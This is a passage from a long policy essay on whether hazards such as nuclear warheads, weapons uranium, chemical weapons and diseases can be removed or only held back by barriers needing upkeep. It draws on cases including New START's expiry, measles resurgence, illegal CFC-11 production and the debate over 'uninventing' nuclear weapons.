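Most of the world's warheads have not reached even the second row. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Their armed forces could use 9,745 of these, including 4,012 that were deployed. The other 2,442 were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

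The Washington Times (2026) reported from the same estimates that the United States had about 1,700 deployed warheads, 1,930 in reserve and 1,300 in retirement. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) describes the reserve as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises, so moving warheads into it is meant to be reversible. Moving a warhead from a submarine into the hedge may reduce the danger of a hasty launch, but the warhead remains intact and still needs guards and maintenance.

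Whether nuclear arsenals appear to be growing or shrinking depends on which warheads are counted. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. They are doing so more slowly than before, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. The number of warheads available for use has risen every year since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

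Dismantling a warhead means separating it into components. The most important is the pit, a plutonium core that conventional explosives squeeze until a chain reaction starts. The Pantex plant in Texas, which dismantles American warheads, stores thousands of pits. Anyone who might want warheads again has reason to keep them, because new pits are very hard to make. The United States stopped producing pits in quantity in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant near Denver halted work, and its current programme did not produce a pit certified for the stockpile until October 2024. Destroying the stored pits would therefore add far more to the time the United States would need to reconstitute its arsenal than taking apart the warheads did.

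### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The US-Russian Megatons to Megawatts programme was the largest removal of weapons material so far. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons into 14,446 tonnes of reactor fuel material and sold it to the United States. For much of that time, the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the weapons uranium contained about 90%. Russian workers cut the metal into shavings, purified it and turned it into a gas. They mixed each part with about 28 parts of uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235, which brought the blend below 5%, too dilute for a bomb.

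The often-quoted figure of 20,000 warheads eliminated by the programme was calculated at 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, not by counting dismantled weapons. Russia also kept the world's largest stock of highly enriched uranium, so it still had plenty for its own arsenal.

Dilution is easier to reverse than the drop from 90% to 5% suggests. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which reflect how much sorting of isotopes a plant must do. By the standard formula, making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium but about 46 from reactor fuel at 4.5%, so roughly three-quarters of the work has already been done in making the fuel. (This assumes the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 in the first case and 0.7% in the second.) A small plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need about 50 weeks to make 25 kilograms from natural uranium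 and about 12 weeks from the fuel.

Burning the fuel in reactors removed most of the remaining hazard. Reactors split most of the uranium-235, and what remains is too dilute to make a bomb much quicker to build. But spent fuel also contains about 1% plutonium, which a country with the right chemical plant could extract. A small part of the original hazard has therefore become a different one. The spent fuel's intense radioactivity makes the plutonium hard to extract, but it fades over the centuries.

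How hard it would be to replace the 500 tonnes depends on who is trying. Russia would need around 96 million separative work units to make that much again from natural uranium, or about three and a half years of its entire enrichment capacity. A terrorist group has no enrichment plant, so the diluted uranium is useless to it.

Plutonium cannot be diluted in a comparable way. Workers can mix it with uranium or other material, but a chemical plant can separate them again without enrichment because they are different elements.

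### Declared and undeclared chemical weapons

On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared American stockpile, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. It held the last of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that eight countries had declared to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors verified the destruction. Russia had finished destroying its share, almost 40,000 tonnes, in September 2017. Both countries took much longer than they had promised, and the American programme cost about $40 billion.

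Some plants burned the chemical agent. Others mixed it with hot water or a caustic solution, which broke its molecules apart, and then treated the waste. Both methods remove the hazard more thoroughly than diluting uranium does, because the waste is not useful for remaking the weapon. But thorough destruction does not guarantee a long reconstitution time. A state with a chemical industry could still make new nerve agent from other ingredients, probably much sooner than a state without enrichment plants could make weapons-grade uranium.

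The inspectors could only verify the destruction of what they knew about. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites had been part of the weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

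Russia's case was similar. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. An assassin needs only a few grams, and inspectors could not realistically find so little in a large country.

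Egypt and North Korea never joined the treaty, so they did not have to declare anything. The total also leaves out abandoned weapons, such as the shells that Japanese forces left in China in 1945, which Japan is still paying to recover. Destroying all the declared stockpiles was a large achievement, but it does not mean that chemical weapons are gone.

### Is any removal complete?

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that nothing really counts as hazard removal. Smallpox virus remains in two freezers and perhaps in others, plutonium pits remain at Pantex, and nerve agents turn up after the countries that made them have certified their stocks as destroyed. Each removal leaves something to guard, so on this view it only shrinks the stock that a barrier must contain.

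The objection is especially hard to answer for smallpox. In *Killing a Killer*, the virologist Grant McFadden (2010) asked whether destroying the declared virus would bring "only an illusion of security". He recalls that the Soviet military had secretly turned the virus into a weapon, and nobody knows whether any hidden stock survives. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov call destruction pointless, because of forgotten vials and because laboratories could now build the virus from synthetic DNA. They work at VECTOR, which would lose its smallpox collection. But the National Academies, which took no position on destruction, also judge that someone could recreate the virus even if every known sample were gone.

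Destroying most of a hazard changes who can cause the harm, so removal is more than another barrier, even though none of the three hazards has disappeared completely. Before eradication, millions of people caught smallpox every year, and any of them could start an outbreak without meaning to. Now an outbreak would almost certainly have to begin with a laboratory, a forgotten sample or a deliberate attack, although the National Academies mention virus in thawing permafrost as a theoretical possibility. Guarding the two buildings that hold the known virus stocks is still barrier maintenance, but it is a far smaller task than vaccinating every generation of children.

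Megatons to Megawatts had a similar effect. Russia kept a nuclear arsenal, but thieves could no longer steal those 500 tonnes and use them in a bomb. This mattered in the 1990s, when the Soviet collapse had left many nuclear sites poorly secured. How much the programme lowered the risk depends on how well Russia guarded the rest.

Removal can also slow a return to danger and make it easier to detect. A government can move stored warheads back to a bomber base in days, and outsiders might not notice until it had finished. Re-enriching diluted uranium takes an enrichment plant, which is hard to hide when it is large, although a state that already enriches uranium for its reactors has some cover. A single confirmed case of smallpox would now be a global emergency, whereas in 1967 it would have been one of millions. The sarin found in Syria in 2017 was strong evidence of a hidden stock or new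 production, because the government had supposedly given up all it had.

These advantages are weaker against someone who has kept a secret stock, because they need no time to rebuild and may give no warning before using it. Disarmament by others can also make the secret stock more valuable, as some opponents of destroying the declared smallpox virus have argued. Vaccines and drugs protect against this danger better than destruction does, which is one reason for WHO to keep its vaccine reserve even if both repositories close.

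Destroying the known smallpox virus would still reduce risk, even if someone has a hidden supply or could synthesize the virus. The 1978 case came from a laboratory that was openly working with smallpox. Closing the repositories would end the risk of a similar accident there, along with the need to inspect them. Whether this is worth more than the drugs that researchers might still develop with live virus depends on how likely an accident is and how much those drugs would help in an outbreak. Neither is well known, and an escape would mostly harm countries other than the two that hold the virus.

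## Barriers that last only while someone maintains them

We can test whether a protection is a barrier of this kind by estimating when the risk would return if everyone working on it stopped tomorrow. Work here includes compliance, such as a government refraining from loading extra warheads onto its missiles. A sarin shell stored in a bunker becomes dangerous as soon as its guards leave, whereas burning the shell removes the danger permanently.

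The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Barrier | Work it needs | When protection fails if the work stops |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Fastening them on every trip | The next trip |
| Limits on deployed warheads | Restraint by each government | Days or weeks for bombers, months or years for missiles |
| Ban on an ozone-destroying gas | Restraint by manufacturers, enforcement | Months for production, years for the damage |
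| Rabies vaccination of dogs | Repeated campaigns | A year or a few years |
| Measles vaccination | Two doses for every new child | About two years |
| Concrete wall around a noisy machine | Almost none | Decades |

In Haddon's terms the wall is passive and seat belts are active, but many barriers that are passive for one person are active for a population. Someone who has had both doses of measles vaccine usually needs no more for life, but health workers have to vaccinate the children born each year. Populations that replace themselves faster need vaccinating more often, which is why dogs need repeated rabies campaigns.

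The stop-work test measures how soon a barrier fails once people stop maintaining it, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to stop. Air traffic control would fail within minutes, yet it has protected passengers for decades because hardly anyone would let it lapse. To judge durability, we also need to know how barriers fail, which can happen in at least five ways: neglect, expiry or withdrawal, evasion, wear, and growth of the hazard behind the barrier.

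### Neglect: measles

How much vaccination a population needs depends on the basic reproductive number, R0, which is the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each patient infects R0 × (1 − p) others on average. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, so p has to exceed 1 − 1/R0. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) uses this threshold for infectious diseases generally.

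Epidemiologists usually put R0 for measles between 12 and 18, which gives a herd immunity threshold between 91.7% and 94.4%. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of the people who receive them, so coverage has to be between 94.5% and 97.4%. The usual target of 95% is near the low end of that range. PAHO (2025) calls on countries to reach it "across all communities, without exception", because a country with a high national average can still have a town where the virus spreads freely.

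The share of US kindergarten children vaccinated against measles has fallen to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). It was about 95% before the covid-19 pandemic. If the vaccine is 97% effective, 92.4% coverage makes 89.6% of the children immune. Each case in that group would then lead to about 1.2 more if R0 is 12, or about 1.9 more if R0 is 18.

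Protection starts to weaken before coverage falls to the threshold. When each patient infects an average of R others and R is below one, a single imported case leads on average to a chain of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the first. With R0 at 12, the chain averages 3.4 cases at 97% coverage, 5.7 at 96% and 17 at 95%. At 92.4%, an outbreak can keep growing until too few susceptible people remain or health workers stop it.

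A lapse in vaccination can take a long time to show. Suppose that births add 1% to a population each year, deaths remove the same number, and 95% of people are immune at the start. If R0 is 15, the herd immunity threshold is 93.3%. If vaccination stopped, immunity would fall below the threshold in just under two years. But if the share of newborns who become immune only slipped from 95% to 90%, the same fall would take about 40 years. Protection fails sooner in real populations because unvaccinated children tend to live near each other and attend the same schools.

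Klepac and colleagues describe a "honeymoon period" after mass vaccination, when cases are rare while the number of people without immunity grows. Parents see few measles cases and conclude that the danger has fallen, although a large outbreak is becoming more likely. Mongolia had such an outbreak in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

The American barrier has failed only in part. Elimination is a demanding standard, and a country can lose it while vaccination still prevents nearly all the harm. By mid-November 2026 the country had recorded more than 5,400 measles cases for the year, and states had reported ten deaths. Before the vaccine, measles infected three to four million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500. Worldwide, measles deaths have fallen to a historic low, which WHO announced ten days after PAHO withdrew the country's elimination status (Global Issues, *Measles deaths hit historic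 low*, 2026).

Countries can also regain measles elimination status. The Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles in 2016, lost that status in 2018 and regained it in 2024 after Venezuela and Brazil stopped their outbreaks. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026), the region lost it again in November 2025 because of sustained transmission in Canada. The region has held the status for about three of the past ten years. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) quotes PAHO's director as saying that Canada has since interrupted its outbreak. The United States has to stop the spread for 12 months to regain its own status, so this would take more than a year even if it stopped the spread quickly.

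### Expiry: New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect on 5 February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, meaning missiles and bombers. It also limited deployed and non-deployed launchers together to 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve for a sudden expansion. The treaty was to last ten years, with an option to extend it for five. Presidents Biden and Putin used the option in 2021, two weeks after Biden's inauguration.

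In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States followed. Both still seem to have stayed close to the treaty's limits. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the State Department's judgment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. American officials had no inspectors in Russia and based that judgment on satellites and other intelligence.

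New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump wants a new treaty instead, and that Russia's foreign minister promised to respect the limits only as long as the United States does. The limits now depend on that conditional promise, with no inspections to verify compliance.

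Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also has no timetable, and Putin said that it would not force countries to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. One hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

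If restraint ended, the United States could load its bombers first, and FAS estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for them. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. Land-based missiles could carry at most 800 warheads, up from 400, but some of that increase would take years. Russia has similar options. If both countries loaded everything they could, each deployed arsenal might nearly double, though FAS considers this highly unlikely.

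New START failed differently from measles vaccination because it had an end date. Its limits would lapse unless both governments agreed on something new, and they had already used the only extension. A treaty with no end date would have bound both countries until one chose to leave, which is usually politically damaging. Negotiators may still have good reasons to include an end date, since a government that fears being trapped may refuse to sign a permanent treaty.

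### Evasion: CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. One of these chemicals is CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to expand insulating foam. The parties agreed to end production worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment kept leaking CFC-11, but those emissions should have declined slowly.

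Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration check this by measuring the air at remote sites around the world. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average before sunlight breaks it down high in the stratosphere. From that rate of loss and the measured concentration, researchers can calculate roughly how much new gas is entering the air. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

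Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported the change in *Nature* in May 2018. They had to rule out shifts in the circulation of the stratosphere, which can also slow the removal of CFC-11. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which suggested a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had begun to carry other industrial chemicals.

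Montzka's team estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, since 2012. More detailed simulations confirmed a rise, though changes in the atmosphere might mean it was up to 50% smaller. The increase did not seem to come from leaks in old products, so the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

Measurements from remote sites could trace the emissions to eastern Asia but not to a specific place within it. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which they found cheaper and better than the legal alternatives.

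In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published better evidence of the location, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations receive air from eastern China on some days and from elsewhere on others. The researchers combined the readings with wind models to work out which areas the extra gas had crossed. They found that emissions from eastern mainland China were on average 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

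This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Rigby's team found no significant increase in other places where they had suitable data, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect one. Nobody has established where the rest of the rise came from.

China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. In February 2021, Montzka and colleagues reported that annual global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the average for 2008–2012. A companion study by Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level, accounting for roughly 60% of the global decline. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement ended most of the cheating, though atmospheric measurements alone cannot prove why factories stopped.

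The repair was incomplete because much of the illegal gas is still inside foam in buildings and will leak out over decades. Montzka's team estimated that illegal production added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to this store, but they expected limited damage to the ozone layer if production stayed low.

Scientists took about six years to detect the breach and publish their findings, and emissions fell roughly a year later, so most of the delay was in detection. Independent measurements exposed the cheating, which had not shown up in the parties' own production reports. CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades, which helped instruments on a mountain in Hawaii pick it up. Few other banned activities leave a trace that can be measured so far from the source.

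### Wear: whooping cough

A barrier can wear down even when everyone does the required work. Whooping cough came back in several Western countries despite high vaccination coverage. Immunity to it fades, and when the disease was common, repeated exposure to the bacterium boosted people's immunity. Vaccination made that exposure rare. Klepac and colleagues add that the bacterium seems to have adapted to the vaccine. The United States recorded about 48,000 cases in 2012, the most since 1955. Infants too young to be vaccinated are at greatest risk.

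Restoring protection required adding doses to the original vaccination schedule. American health authorities introduced a booster for adolescents in the 2000s, and since 2012 they have recommended one in every pregnancy, which also protects the newborn.

A barrier can wear out through use. The global campaign to eradicate malaria, which ran from 1955 to 1969, relied heavily on insecticides and drugs. Mosquitoes and parasites that could survive them multiplied, and this resistance was the main reason the campaign failed. Heavier spraying would have made resistance spread faster, so spending more on maintenance does not always preserve a barrier.

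### Growth: warheads outside the treaty

Like the inspectorate whose staff stayed the same while the number of plants grew, New START would have contained a smaller share of the problem in 2025 than in 2011, even with perfect compliance. It limited only the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia. SIPRI estimated that China had about 240 warheads when the treaty took effect and at least 600 by January 2025. Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons were also outside the treaty.

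China's nuclear build-up contributed to the treaty's end, because American officials increasingly argued that limiting two countries made little sense while a third expanded its arsenal. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, listed China's build-up and the Russian weapons outside the treaty as priorities. Renewing the old limits would have preserved a useful barrier, but it would not have addressed either complaint.

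### How long laws last

These cases may overrepresent failure, because people notice the barriers that fail. To find a fairer sample, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote probably has much the same support as one that wins 49.5%, so luck largely decides which becomes law. Any later difference between the proposals that passed and those that failed is therefore mostly an effect of passing. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

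Just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed, so passing raised the chance of having the policy by about 40 percentage points. Much of the initial gap closed in the early years and decades, as supporters of defeated proposals won on a later attempt. Supporters of land conservation also try again after narrow defeats. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that places where a conservation vote barely failed later held an average of about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed.

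Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of passing a policy has a half-life of about 50 years. The effect fades more slowly later on, so passing a policy probably keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average. Charity evaluators had often assumed about five years. The finding is also evidence against Rethink Priorities' guess that risk reductions seldom last more than 50 years, at least for reductions that consist of a law.

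The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention. Proposals get on the ballot when interest in them is unusually high. Interest later returns to normal, so few people try to repeal what passed or revive what failed. Policies persisted less if they attracted more news coverage before the vote, or if legislators can easily adjust them, as with taxes, where a defeated proposal often returns in a weaker form. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect of passing is about a quarter smaller after a century, because many of them would have passed eventually.

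Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy or some version of it was in force, not whether anyone enforced it or whether it still worked. A vaccination requirement could remain law for a century while officials exempted anyone who asked. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about the protection a barrier gives than about its legal part.

These findings apply only partly to international agreements. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries, but neither sample consists of treaties. A law without an end date stays in force even if everyone forgets about it, whereas New START needed attention to stay in force. Rival governments also watch each other's weapons closely, so interest is less likely to fade, and no court can make a major power stay in a treaty it wants to leave. The findings fit the Montreal Protocol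 better, since it has no end date and works largely through national laws that few voters think about.

Arms control treaties can become more durable after signing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. But the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although neither had an end date. There are too few major arms treaties to calculate a meaningful survival rate.

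### What makes a barrier durable

In the earlier calculation, a barrier repaired within two years on average did nearly as well as permanent removal. Those two years have to include the time before anyone notices the failure. If scientists had found the CFC-11 emissions after two years, most of the illegal production might never have happened. More monitoring stations near industrial regions would shorten the delay, and they cost little compared with the phase-out.

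Quick detection is of limited use if repair is difficult. American intelligence could follow Russia's warhead numbers fairly well without inspections, but restoring the treaty required two presidents to agree in the middle of a war. Budget cuts have also shrunk the American offices that would negotiate and carry out a successor treaty. Repairing the CFC-11 ban was easier, because officials had to stop a limited number of producers and foam factories. To restore measles vaccination, officials have to reach millions of families, some of whom have decided against the vaccine.

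Repairing a barrier also requires people who want it restored. The Montreal Protocol had such supporters almost from the start, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases and a fund financed by richer countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Children who never catch measles are a much larger group of beneficiaries, but neither they nor their parents can tell which of them the vaccine saved.

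Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies generally build up their own support over time, so a barrier's designers cannot count on beneficiaries emerging later to defend it. This hardly matters for a law that costs nothing to keep, since it stays in force even if everyone forgets about it. But a vaccination programme or an inspectorate needs money and staff every year, and it loses them through neglect.

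## Dangerous knowledge that remains after the hazard is gone

People who doubt that nuclear disarmament could last often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. A group of prominent American defence scholars, quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that it "cannot be undone".

The saying combines two claims. The first is that people will go on knowing that nuclear weapons are possible and roughly how they work, which is almost certainly true. The second is that anyone who knows this much could soon rebuild the weapons, so destroying them would achieve little. The second claim does not follow from the first, and it may be true of some technologies but not others.

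People have abandoned plenty of technologies without forgetting them. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Project Orion, whose physicists spent years designing a rocket propelled by nuclear explosions. The idea is still in libraries, and nobody has built the rocket. But governments never had much need for Orion, while nine of them think they need warheads. If they disarmed and one later changed its mind, the important question would be how much of the original work it had to repeat.

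### Documents, skill, materials and organisation

Explicit knowledge can be put into words, diagrams or computer files, so a stranger can copy it. Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't record in this way. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which parents teach by running alongside the child rather than with a manual. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi had a political purpose, because he feared state planning of science and thought officials could never possess knowledge so personal to researchers.

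Neither kind of knowledge is enough without materials and an organisation. Someone who has read everything published about plutonium still has to obtain it, and at the peak of the wartime project 45,000 people were building the reactors that made it. An organisation also has to recruit and pay staff and coordinate their work.

Documents, skills, materials and laboratories last for very different lengths of time. A widely copied document will survive almost anything short of social collapse, while a skill may last only as long as the careers of the people who have it. Plutonium stays usable for decades in a guarded store, but a government can close a laboratory with a single budget decision. MacKenzie asked readers to picture a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, in which nobody alive had ever driven. Its libraries might still hold books on motor mechanics, but in a sense its people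 would have uninvented the car.

### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in a similar, qualified sense. The argument has three premises:

1. Making nuclear weapons takes tacit skill as well as documents.
2. People pass this skill on by working together, and they lose it if they stop practising.
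3. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill would die without successors.

Anyone who wanted the weapons after that would have to reinvent them, even if diagrams had survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why recreating a tacit skill should be easier than creating it the first time. They say the need for such skill slows the work, and suggest that other countries might discover the effort before it succeeded in a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies.

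Few people dispute that skills fade or that people die, so most of the disagreement is about the first premise. The early history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, supports it. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff was about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from engineering work the physicists had not foreseen.

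### What weapons designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American design laboratory. By then designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. They insisted that the programs still left out important physics and considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield was within 25% of it. An experienced designer knew which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer with a suitable degree needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training.

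Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write down what designers know in a classified textbook but could not.

Manufacturing depended on judgement too. When a part was nicked or scratched, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

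The designers had a motive for saying this, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and opponents of the ban had reason to stress that no computer could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit skill, and neither did the computing specialists, who had more reason to defend their programs. A stronger objection is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons, and a larger, simpler weapon leaves more room for error.

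### How the bomb spread

If documents were enough, countries that started later should have finished faster. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists took part |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of an American bomb, from a spy |
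| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

No later program built a nuclear weapon faster than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet case is the most informative, because the designers had excellent documents but no contact with the people who wrote them. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

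Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They hoped that a manual written from memory would save them from repeating all the work. In 1944 British planners expected to employ fewer than 400 people on all atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki but had to change the design along the way.

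American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested bomb design, and Pakistani engineers still took years to master it. One official said that having a design doesn't mean you can build the weapon on the first try.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually takes far more people and money than design does, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Most of these countries were also poorer than the United States.

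Livermore offers a cleaner comparison because its staff could use American stocks of material and read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. But Livermore was deliberately trying something new. The foreign programmes mostly stayed closer to proven ideas, and all seem to have succeeded with their first test. This weakens the case that lost skill would keep a country from rearming. Reinvention was slow and expensive, but these countries did it within about ten years.

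A list of successes leaves out the countries that failed, and Iraq is the best documented of these. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with ample money and acquired specialised machines from Western companies, along with relevant computer programs. Iraq still had no weapon by 1991, partly because an Israeli air raid had disabled a reactor in 1981. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that a shortage of skilled people held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

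Dennis, writing in a CIA journal, concludes from much the same history that missing skill probably won't stop a weapons programme. But it makes early failures more likely, raises the cost and delays the result, which gives other governments time to act. In the terms used for removed hazards, the need for tacit knowledge lengthens the reconstitution time.

### A bomb design from unclassified sources

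Livermore had tested part of the first premise itself in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the laboratory recruited young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to see whether they could produce a credible design using only unclassified information. They did so in under three years.

The result is strong evidence that people can design a first weapon without training under experienced designers. It provides much less evidence about manufacturing, because the physicists built nothing and had no nuclear material. The British and Soviet teams had many of their worst problems in manufacturing, after the design stage.

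MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that several other things would help someone starting again. That person would know that a bomb could be built, which the first designers did not, and this knowledge has influenced governments before. Britain's test in 1952 helped to persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build a bomb. China's test in 1964 similarly encouraged poorer countries.

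Relevant skills would also survive outside weapons laboratories, especially in the nuclear power industry. A government or terrorist group that wanted only a crude device might avoid much of the work. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building one would be fairly easy for anyone who had the nuclear material. Others disagreed, and Taylor later co-authored an assessment that gave more weight to the range of expertise required. Nobody is known to have tried, so the question remains open.

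With these concessions, the case for uninvention is strongest for small, powerful warheads that fit on missiles and weakest for a single crude bomb. Even a crude programme may be hard to hide. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi note that South Africa took some short cuts with its small, secret programme, and that American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail.

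### Skill that changes form

In a 2007 reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that they had focused too much on designers. Sims said the skill needed for nuclear weapons is spread across many specialties, including engineering, manufacturing and materials science, so it would not disappear when a few dozen designers retired. Sims also expected skill to change form as circumstances changed, rather than vanish.

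Events after the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 fit this view quite well. The government paid for new laboratories, experiments and simulations so that staff could judge the condition of ageing warheads without exploding any. In a later paper, Sims and Christopher Henke described this as a repair in which the laboratories replaced one way of knowing about weapons with another. Younger staff who had never seen a test learned to make judgements from simulations.

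It is less clear that the new skill is as good as the old one. During an earlier voluntary halt in testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, laboratory staff came to trust their computer programs more, especially after some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. Today's programs are far better, and the specialists believe they now understand that problem. But the episode shows that people's judgments can become less accurate for years while they remain confident in them.

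It is hard to estimate how long a disarmed country would need to rebuild nuclear weapons, because both the country and its rivals might overrate what its remaining experts could do. Fear that a rival would rearm quickly could then drive a new arms race, even if neither side was able to rebuild quickly.

Sims's reply also applies better to a country that keeps its arsenal than to one that gives it up. Skill changed form at Los Alamos because the laboratory stayed open and the government spent heavily on it. If nobody pays people to practise the new form of a skill, they will probably lose it, as they would have lost the old one.

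### Taking the institutions apart

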